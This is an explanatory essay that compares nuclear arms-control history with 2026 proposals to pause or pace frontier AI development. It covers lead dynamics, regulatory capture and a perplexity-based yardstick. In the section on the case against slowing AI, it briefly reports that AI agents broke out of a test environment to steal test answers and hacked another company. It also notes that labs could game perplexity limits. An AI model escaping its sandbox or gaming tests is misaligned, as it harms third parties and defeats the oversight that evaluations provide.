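States with no nuclear weapons have often welcomed limits that India called discriminatory. At the session where Ghose rejected the test ban, Belarus supported a full and unconditional ban, and Bangladesh hoped the treaty would be finished within days. Neither country had tests to give up, and the treaty would restrain countries that did. Most countries have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though it is unequal, and one benefit is that their neighbours promise not to build the bomb either.

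Ukraine's delegate told the same session that the country had just sent away the last of the warheads it inherited from the Soviet Union. Russia, which kept its own, invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the warheads it gave up, so nobody knows whether keeping them would have prevented the invasions. But a weaker state deciding whether to accept limits has good reason to ask who will protect it afterwards.

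### How China sees limits on AI

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government wrote that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposed technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. This was plainly a complaint about the United States, which had restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China a year earlier and tightened the rules that same month.

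China has since set up an institution to pursue the demand for a greater say. On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan but no major Western democracy, according to *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026). Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years and presented the body as an answer to "the call of the Global South". He was asking for access to the technology and influence over its rules. Hajdari saw no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down, though China had signed an international declaration on AI safety in 2023 and held talks with Washington on the subject.

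The leader imposed the chip controls on the follower without any agreement. Kyle Chan, an American scholar of Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the controls shocked the Chinese leadership into making self-sufficiency in chips a priority (Chan 2026). Before 2023, Nvidia held at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips. In 2025, Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent of it. Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI for now but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run. A follower that expects this has less reason to limit its own progress in exchange for the leader's goodwill.

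The controls also give China grounds to object to a pause. If both countries stopped training new models, each would keep the chips it already had, much as India would keep its plutonium under a production ban. The American stock is growing far faster. Chan reports that four American companies plan to spend $650 billion this year, mostly on AI infrastructure, while Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, plans to spend about $53 billion over three years. If the controls stayed in place, China would have to stop training while the United States still denied it the means to catch up. Dario Amodei's appeal of September 2026, which combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls, was open to this objection.

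A pause might still hurt China less than these figures suggest. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers care more about putting AI to work in factories, hospitals and government than about reaching artificial general intelligence first. They could keep doing that with existing models.

Five scholars at Fudan University's AI governance centre wrote an analysis of Anthropic's proposal, which isn't an official statement. They barely discuss China's position, and focus mostly on Anthropic's motives and the difficulty of carrying out a pause. They note that Amodei had not signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and that Anthropic released new models within days of its own appeal. They also cite a Financial Times report that the company had sent six engineers to the US National Security Agency to help it use a Claude model and design offensive cyber operations. They argue that a company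 doing such work is less persuasive when it asks the whole world to stop for safety's sake.

On feasibility, they point out that developers can train models covertly in private data centres, and that several generations of AI could appear while diplomats negotiated. A pause among the leading companies would also leave out thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source projects. They think no major state is inclined to restrict itself voluntarily.

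The scholars raise lock-in only in their survey of reactions to the proposal, where it concerns companies. They quote Holger Mueller of Constellation Research, a technology advisory firm, who asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition or to slow its rivals while it caught its breath. They come closest to a national complaint when they warn that a pause led by companies could become a tool of geopolitical rivalry and worsen the imbalance in global governance, but they never claim that it would hold China in second place. The commentator Li Yuhua did warn, on the website Huxiu, that American safety standards could limit China's ability to catch up, but Li doesn't speak for the government either.

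These objections need different answers. Better inspection could ease some of the Fudan scholars' doubts about feasibility, and a proposal from governments would depend less on Anthropic's motives. Neither would address Li's fear about what China would be allowed to build and buy while the agreement lasted.

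## The view that a slowdown gives the lead to a rival

Li Yuhua fears that a slowdown would hold China back, but many American officials fear that it would let China catch up. A leader that stops gives up further progress, while a follower can use the time to copy what the leader has already done. If the follower also cheats, the leader may find out only after the follower has caught up. Because the leader expects to stay ahead without an agreement, it needs a good reason to sign one.

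After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the US government debated in secret whether to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb or to hold back in the hope that the Soviet Union would too.

### The hydrogen bomb

On 5 October 1949 Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an all-out effort to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb. The Super would use an atomic bomb to ignite hydrogen fuel and might be hundreds of times as powerful as existing weapons, but nobody yet knew how to make one. Eight days later the physicist Edward Teller warned that if the Russians demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless", as the historians Galison and Bernstein recount.

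The Commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the hydrogen bomb within five years, but none of the eight members present would endorse one. Six wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the bomb. They accepted that the Soviet Union might build it anyway, but argued that an American programme wouldn't deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union ever used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

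The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the American promise to depend on the Soviet response. They proposed inviting all nations to pledge not to develop such weapons. The pledge would need no inspectors, because the United States would very probably detect a test from outside the country conducting it, and would still have its atomic bombs if another nation cheated.

Galison and Bernstein point out that the two groups never confronted their disagreement. The majority thought the United States would be safe without the bomb whatever the Soviet Union did. Fermi and Rabi's condition implied that the United States would need the bomb if the Soviet Union built one, but they didn't explain why.

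The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against the hydrogen bomb. According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners told President Truman that the question was too large for them to settle. Oppenheimer had told a colleague that the Soviet Union would build the bomb only if the United States did. Dean Acheson, by now secretary of state, could not see why American restraint would lead the Soviets to hold back. McGeorge Bundy, later a national security adviser to two presidents, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that Oppenheimer never gave a solid reason for this hope.

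The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb, and that American restraint "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere". On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three senior advisers on the question for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build it, and when they nodded, he said that in that case there was no choice.

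The Joint Chiefs were right that the Soviet Union would not wait. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996), by the Russian physicist German Goncharov, dates the first Soviet order to work on a hydrogen bomb to 10 June 1948, more than a year and a half before Truman's decision. But the order was a response to American research. That March, the spy Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviets a detailed description of the research, which their leaders took as evidence that the United States might be close to a major advance.

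Truman's announcement then seems to have hurried the Soviets. Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* reports that a Soviet committee discussed the bomb within four days. On 26 February the government ordered its scientists to build a one-megaton device and to test a smaller model by June 1952. American restraint might have slowed this programme, but nothing in Goncharov's account suggests that restraint would have stopped it.

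### What restraint would have cost

The physicist Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed the majority's advice and the Soviet Union had not. His article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), distinguishes a true superbomb, in which a small atomic explosion can ignite any amount of hydrogen fuel, from bombs that get only part of their energy from fusion. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of the second kind in August 1953. Its yield was about 400 kilotons, less than the 500 kilotons of an ordinary atomic bomb the United States had already tested.

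York assumes that this Soviet test would have set off a crash programme in the United States, which by then would have had better computers and more experience of fusion from its work on smaller bombs.

| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What happened** | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
| **US holds back, Soviet programme keeps its pace** | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 | between 2 months ahead and 5 months behind |
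| **US holds back, Soviet programme slows without American tests to spur it** | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 | roughly 1 to 3 years |

York thought the last case was the most likely. In the worst case, the United States would have lost its whole three-year lead in this weapon through restraint, as Strauss and Teller feared. York denied that this would have been a disaster, because it takes years to get from a first test to a large number of usable bombs, the United States could produce them faster, and it had its atomic stockpile in the meantime.

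Many people in the 1950s believed that the United States had narrowly escaped disaster. Time's *The H-Bomb Delay* summarised two Washington reporters' conclusion that opposition to the bomb had nearly cost America its nuclear superiority. York's dates make that hard to believe. Bundy accepted York's technical argument but thought it politically hopeless, because no president who stayed out of the race alone could have survived the news of a Soviet breakthrough.

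Bundy's main complaint was that nobody gave Truman a third choice, which could have been a ban on hydrogen bomb tests based on Fermi and Rabi's pledge. Both countries could have continued theoretical work, but neither could have been sure it had a weapon without a test that the other would detect. The United States would have risked less than in York's worst case, because it could have kept designing the bomb while it waited. Bundy found no record that anyone in government asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate.

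### Putting off the first test

One more attempt came in 1952. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had found a workable design, and the first full test was due on 1 November. Vannevar Bush, who had organised American military research during the Second World War, urged Acheson to postpone it and seek a ban on such tests. A State Department disarmament panel, chaired by Oppenheimer and including Bush, did the same.

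The panel argued that a successful test would prove that a hydrogen bomb was possible and push the Soviet Union to build its own. The United States was far enough ahead in atomic bombs to risk a delay. It also had more to lose than the Soviet Union from a world with hydrogen bombs, because it and its allies had more targets suited to such weapons.

Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, replied that if a ban favoured the United States, the Soviet Union would use the time to catch up on design and then break the ban with its own test. He doubted that outside monitoring would always be good enough. He also hoped that getting the bomb first might frighten the Soviet Union into accepting disarmament. Acheson and the secretary of defence dismissed the panel's idea in October, and Truman never saw it. The test, named Mike, went ahead on schedule and yielded about 10 megatons.

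The test did spur the Soviet Union, as the panel had predicted. A month later Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet nuclear programme, ordered its scientists to "marshal every effort". But they spent much of the next year on unsuccessful designs. Goncharov writes that a second big American test, on 1 March 1954, convinced them that an effective design existed. By the end of April they had found its central principle.

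An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists suggested that Soviet scientists may have learned the secret of the hydrogen bomb by analysing fallout from Mike, the American test of 1952. Their equipment was probably not good enough for that, and the timing in Goncharov's account doesn't fit well either. Knowing that the bomb worked may have helped them more. A leader that presses ahead can therefore help its rival catch up by showing it what is possible.

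Nitze hoped that the bomb would frighten the Soviet Union into disarming, but it did not. He also predicted that the Soviet Union would exploit a ban. That prediction was never tested, because the United States never proposed one. Bundy, the panel's secretary, thought that 1952 was the last chance to keep the weapon out of the world, but he did not claim that Stalin would have agreed.

### The testing halt of 1958–61

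Events a few years later gave Nitze's argument more support. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop all nuclear testing if other countries did. It had just finished a series of tests, and the United States was about to start one, so an immediate halt would have held back the United States much more than the Soviet Union. The Americans went ahead with their tests. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva.

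Both countries hurried to test before the halt. The United States carried out 77 tests in 1958 and the Soviet Union 34, the last of them a few days after the halt was supposed to begin. Neither then tested a weapon for almost three years. They never turned the halt into a treaty, partly because they could not agree on inspection. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France began testing in February 1960, and Moscow complained that this helped the whole Western alliance.

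At the end of August 1961, with the Geneva talks still open, the Soviet Union announced that it would test again. It set off the first bomb on 1 September and more than 50 within about two months, including one of 50 megatons, the largest man-made explosion ever. Such a series takes months to prepare, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had told his weapons scientists in July that it was coming.

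The United States carried out an underground test within two weeks, but it did not test in the atmosphere again until late April 1962. In a broadcast that March, President Kennedy said that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for experiments that might never take place, or hold its laboratories on standby in case another country broke an agreement. He promised never again to offer a halt without inspection. This episode is the best nuclear evidence for the leader's case, because both countries had stopped testing but only one was ready to start again at once.

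The Soviet Union still did not take the lead. When the halt began, the United States had carried out nearly 200 tests and the Soviet Union just over 80, and the halt preserved that difference for almost three years. Kennedy acknowledged that the new Soviet tests had brought substantial gains in weaponry. But in November 1961, as they were ending, he said that the United States would not trade places with any nation in total military strength. He had a political reason to reassure people at that point, but by March, when he was announcing new American tests, he had a reason to alarm them. Even then, he warned mainly about what further Soviet tests might achieve if the West stood still. The United States went on to carry out more tests than the Soviet Union in 1962.

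Andrei Sakharov, one of the bomb's Soviet designers, thought the halt had been good for his own side. At the July meeting he passed Khrushchev a note objecting that new tests would mainly benefit the United States. He also feared that fallout would kill large numbers of people. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others and, according to Times Higher Education's *Dr Strangelove vs St Sakharov*, told him not to "try to tell us what to do or how to behave".

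### Rivals who want a different order

Some American opponents of arms control draw a general lesson from the Soviet record. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues that China and Russia have no reason to accept limits that would help preserve the present international order. In his view, they are building up their forces to replace it with one in which America no longer predominates, while the United States is content with the order and sees arms control as a way to make it stable. He favours continuing discussions with both countries, but not negotiations.

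Trachtenberg's main historical example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need fewer missiles once it no longer had to overcome such defences. Instead, the Soviet Union's biggest build-up of large missiles able to threaten American forces came after the treaty. In Trachtenberg's view, the Soviet Union had signed to hold back a technology in which the United States was ahead. He also quotes the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when countries need it least, and cites repeated Soviet and Russian violations of other treaties.

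The build-up is good evidence that the two governments expected different things from the treaty, but weaker evidence that limits fail, because SALT I, signed the same day, capped missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. Both countries then added thousands of warheads, as the terms allowed.

Trachtenberg's argument also goes too far if it means that rivals must want the same world before they can agree on anything. Enemies can share an interest in avoiding war, as Schelling and Halperin argued, and a government that hopes to overturn the international order has to survive to do it. But Trachtenberg does identify a point that supporters of restraint can miss, which is that "stability" can sound like lock-in to rivals even though it sounds neutral to the leading country. The Chinese critics of American proposals largely agree with him on this.

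### The case against slowing AI

Trachtenberg writes about nuclear weapons, but American officials and technology executives say similar things about AI. When Anthropic proposed the option of a global pause in June 2026, TRT World's *Anthropic suggests pause of global AI development, warning that 'human role narrowing'* reported that these officials and executives had repeatedly argued that any slowdown risked giving China a decisive strategic edge. The US government has also been trying to extend its lead. Hajdari describes a cable of 16 July in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to promote American AI products as the best available and to call efforts to build rivals from scratch a waste of time and resources.

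Anthropic itself accepted part of the argument when it warned of letting "the least cautious actors" catch up. On that view, if a careful developer stops, AI development continues and people who take more risks end up with the most advanced systems.

It isn't obvious that those people are Chinese. According to observers cited by Hajdari, many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on raw capability. Chinese models must still pass government safety and content reviews before release, although the rules don't cover later changes. Nolan reports that agents from OpenAI, an American company, broke out of their test environment in July to steal the answers to a test. Hugging Face, a company they hacked, contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own work.

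The argument for staying ahead has grown stronger as AI has begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic regularly gives its models the code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. In May 2025 its model averaged about a threefold speedup. By April 2026 a newer one averaged about 52-fold, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The figure depends on how inefficient the original code is, and it doesn't mean Anthropic's research as a whole runs 52 times faster. But if each generation of AI helps build the next, a rival that carries on during a pause could gain more than the length of the pause suggests.

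A country that fell behind in AI might also have less protection than the United States would have had if it fell behind on the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee argued that the American stockpile of atomic bombs would deter the Soviet Union even if the Soviets got the hydrogen bomb first. Nuclear weapons would still deter an invasion of the United States, but they might not deter cyberattacks, and they would do little to help American companies compete against a rival with much better AI.

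### How big the lead is

The size of the American lead determines how much a slowdown would put at risk. Hajdari cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0, in March 2026. This was a difference of 2.7 per cent. The scores come from a website called Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. On such a scale, the chance that a voter prefers the American model is

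1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56 per cent.

That is a small advantage. (Hajdari also gives a gap of more than 1,300 points for May 2023, which must be a mistake, because the same formula implies that voters preferred the American model more than 99.9 per cent of the time.) But votes on answers are weak evidence of which model is better at hacking or AI research, where a lead might matter most. The comparison also leaves out models that companies have not released to the public. By April Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos Preview, which it made available only to selected organisations.

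Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025, before much of the recent acceleration, that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. Unlike the other figure, theirs measures the time it would take to close the gap. Neither figure establishes how far ahead the American laboratories are at the end of 2026, but neither suggests that they could stop alone for a year and expect to stay ahead.

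### Using the lead

A leader can use some of its lead to make its systems safer and stay ahead if it resumes before the follower catches up. The 1952 panel made a similar argument, that America's stock of atomic bombs meant the country could accept a delay. AI companies would have to use the time well. Some temporarily slowed their work after security failures, but the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler later told Fortune (2026) that they still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent such failures. He wanted all the leading companies to slow down predictably, in ways outsiders could verify.

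Anthropic's offer, *Pacing the Frontier* and the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues also concern a joint slowdown, so the objection that China would overtake America if America stopped alone does not apply to them. Trump, whose officials have accused Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers, said after visiting Beijing that he had discussed cooperating with China on AI safety.

Opponents of a joint slowdown therefore have to argue, as Nitze did, that the rival would use the agreement to catch up and then break it. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) predicts that every government and company would be strongly tempted to break such an agreement, given the supposed advantages of leading in AI. That temptation existed with hydrogen bombs too, but a country had to set off an explosion that others could detect to be sure its bomb worked, whereas an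 AI developer can test a new model inside its own data centre.

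## The view that an AI slowdown protects the leading developers

American officials fear that a slowdown would let China catch up. Many start-ups, investors and makers of free models fear instead that it would protect the leading AI companies, which would help write the rules, comply with them easily and face fewer challengers afterwards. Either could happen, depending on the terms. Rules that bind only the most advanced developers would help their rivals catch up, but the leaders would benefit if newcomers couldn't afford to comply.

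### How a rule can favour the firms ahead

Much of the cost of complying with safety rules is the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose every developer has to spend $20 million a year on testing, security and lawyers. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but 20 per cent for one with sales of $100 million. If the small company had been making a profit of $15 million a year, it now loses $5 million and may close. If the large company then picks up half of the small company's sales, or $50 million, and makes 60 cents of profit on each extra dollar, it earns another $30 million. After paying for its own compliance, it is $10 million better off.

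Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Steven Salop and David Scheffman, who named the idea in 1983, showed that a firm can profit from an expense it also bears if the expense hurts its rivals more.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. Critics of the AI companies tend to use the term also for cases where an honest regulator unintentionally raises small firms' costs.

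Licences cause delay as well as expense. An established company can live on its existing products while it waits for permission to train or release a new model, but a start-up may run out of cash. A capability threshold can also stop newcomers at a level the leaders have already passed, especially if the leaders may keep selling their existing models. Mittal, in *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, compares an AI pause to India's License Raj, the system of permits and quotas that followed independence. The system was partly meant to stop the rich from dominating a poor country, but big businesses survived by hiring lawyers and cultivating friends in government, while the rules kept small producers from growing. Mittal, a former aide to Republican leaders in Congress, expects a pause to favour big companies in the same way, because regulators would rely on the largest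 AI companies' expertise to define what was banned.

Limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would remove some of the leaders' lowest-priced competitors. There is also a real safety argument for such limits. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that developers restrict access to a released model if a similar one turns out to be dangerous. Developers can't restrict access to a model that people have already downloaded, so those who joined the scheme would not openly release frontier models. They could still openly release less advanced models, which make up the vast majority of models.

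AI companies split over this question in July 2026. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter defending open-weight models that 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. They argued that relying on a few closed providers weakens competition and creates single points of failure. Anthropic didn't sign. It replied that it had never advocated banning open-weight models but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation lets competitors catch up for less money, so a crackdown would protect the leaders' investment whether or not it improved safety. The signatories had interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells chips for running these models.

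### The pause letter and the call for licences

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had no competing product to protect, but also Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, and Elon Musk, who had incorporated a new AI company on 9 March. The press didn't find out about Musk's company until April.

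Some people suspected that Musk, who was behind in AI, wanted to hold back the leader. A limit set at GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI at once, while a company that had not yet built anything could have used the six months to hire researchers and buy chips. The labs did not pause, and Musk's company released its first model that November.

Sam Altman, whose company would have had to stop first, did not sign. On 16 May he testified before a US Senate subcommittee. His written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, called for regulation that would encourage safety while letting people benefit from the technology. In answer to senators' questions, he went further and proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He said the rules should not slow down smaller companies, open-source projects or academic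 researchers. Six days later, OpenAI repeated that projects below a significant capability threshold should need neither licences nor audits.

Those exemptions didn't satisfy people who wanted to release powerful models freely. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of trying to capture the regulation of AI. Meta was giving away its Llama models, so a licensing system could have disrupted its plans.

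OpenAI's later conduct doesn't look like a steady campaign for licences. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be disastrous. If OpenAI wanted licences as a defence against competitors, it gave up on them quickly, but it also stopped asking for a rule that would have bound OpenAI itself. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complaining that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

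### Anthropic and the White House

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that people should be afraid of AI systems they don't fully understand. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising President Trump on AI at the time, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

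Anthropic had endorsed one of those laws, California's SB 53, a month earlier. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and makes developers report serious incidents. Amodei responded to Sacks a week later that the law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He added that Anthropic had tens of thousands of start-ups as customers, so harming them made no sense.

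The exemption is a good answer to the concern about start-ups, because exempt companies have no compliance costs, but it is less convincing for large rivals. Anthropic had already published a safety plan of the kind the law requires, so the law cost it less than it would cost a big competitor that had never written one. No evidence shows that Anthropic supported the law for this reason, and a company that thinks a practice is sensible will naturally both adopt it and recommend it to others.

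In June 2026, the accusation came back when Anthropic proposed the option of a global pause. The proposal came three days after the company filed confidentially to go public and five days before it released new models. TRT World reported that White House officials and others in the industry saw the proposal as a strategy to slow rivals, using safety as a pretext.

The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. A company preparing to sell shares benefits if investors think its product is extraordinarily powerful, and warnings of danger can encourage that belief. But investors also pay for growth, which a pause would interrupt. The company broke no promise with its new models, since its offer was conditional, but the models do show that making the offer required no sacrifice at the time.

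In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were gambling with people's lives. According to Curi and colleagues, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, though he thought Anthropic was trying its best. These statements count against the idea that Anthropic's warnings are only marketing, since Coxon gave up a job to make his.

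### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

By then OpenAI had begun to argue for shared restraint as well. In September 2026, while the company was reporting rapid progress, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the end of that month, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Altman later presented OpenAI's idea for measuring progress as a way to develop the standards promised in the accord.

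Pachocki (2026) set out that idea on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The paper published OpenAI's internal figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and suggested that developers use perplexity to compare their models and set common safety limits. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a broader proposal. Downes (2026) quotes its two principles, that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive threshold.

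To measure perplexity, researchers give a model a text it has not seen and record the probability *p* that it gives to each word, or part of a word, just before seeing it. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text, and

perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words each time. Lower perplexity is better. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge quantity of text. The measurement therefore leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and gets rewards for doing them well.

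Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed Pachocki's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. The most important is that loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. The figures below are those Kaplan gives for OpenAI's models, as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests.

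| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | about 0.90 | 127 |
| **o1** | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | about 0.90 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | about 0.88 | 137 |

An agreement among labs not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

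Kaplan's second objection, reported in 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), is that labs could raise a model's perplexity without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that gave every word containing a Z a probability of zero could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite. Less obvious tricks would also work. If the model with a perplexity of 4 learned to give one word in a hundred a probability of one in a billion, and predicted the rest as before, its loss would rise from 1.39 to 0.99 × 1.39 + 0.01 × 20.7 ≈ 1.58, and its perplexity to about 4.9. Auditors would have to read the training code and data to catch this, and Larsen and colleagues warn that it may be unclear what counts as cheating when a lab changes its methods.

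The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between labs. He wanted to combine it with other measurements, so the two companies disagree less than it might seem. Kaplan would add a score for the finished model's overall capability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

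### Whom a yardstick favours

Labs improve their models in different ways, so any single measure slows some of them more than others. A limit on perplexity most constrains labs that are advancing through better pretraining, and leaves room for labs whose strength is reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability has risen about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If that applied to the leading labs, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, and the labs that were best at the later stages of training would make most of the remaining progress.

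A limit on compute would favour different companies. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, many of them far fewer. California's SB 53 uses that figure to define a frontier model. A lab with efficient methods can therefore build a leading model that stays below such a threshold, while a less efficient competitor crosses it with a weaker one. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws in several countries assumed AI would improve through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods.

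Each lab now measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so Kaplan says that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared. A common limit on loss would require labs to test their models on the same text. If a lab had trained its models on a lot of similar material, they would predict the text well and reach the limit sooner, so each lab would have an incentive to argue for a text that its models predicted badly. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could produce a shared dataset fairly easily.

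None of this shows that either company picked its measure to hurt the other. Perplexity was not obviously a convenient choice for OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has improved greatly since. A cap on perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period, but it would now restrict pretraining, which is improving quickly. Kaplan's preferred capability score would count gains from reinforcement learning, including Anthropic's own.

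### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Altman and Brockman credit competition with giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Competition law rests on the same belief, and it makes agreeing to slow down legally risky for AI companies. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that break it can face criminal charges and private lawsuits for three times the damage they caused. The European Union's treaty is more specific. It prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", as an agreement to pause AI training would.

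Regulators have punished competitors for agreeing to hold back technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. Unlike the carmakers, AI labs would be delaying a technology that might endanger the public, but good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 an American association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because engineers who competed on price might do dangerous work. The US Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful, leaving that judgement to Congress.

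The law gives companies more freedom to ask a government for a rule than to make one among themselves. The Supreme Court settled this in 1965 in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*. A small mine operator alleged that large mining companies and the miners' union had agreed on high wages to drive small mines out of business, and had lobbied the government for a higher minimum wage on some coal contracts. The Court held that joint lobbying is legal even if its purpose is to eliminate competition. AI companies may therefore jointly ask Congress for a mandatory slowdown, even one that would ruin their smaller rivals. A slowdown they arranged privately would be legally riskier, even if it were fairer to those rivals.

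Alaga and Schuett call competition law one of the main obstacles to their scheme, in which all frontier developers would pause related work whenever one of them found a sufficiently dangerous capability. They describe four versions. In the first, each developer responds to public pressure without a binding agreement. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, who notifies the other developers when one developer's model fails its tests. In the fourth, the law requires them to pause. The second version looks most like a cartel, and the fourth avoids the competition law problem because the companies would be obeying the government. Alaga and Schuett suggest that an independent third party, as in the third version, could ease some of the concerns.

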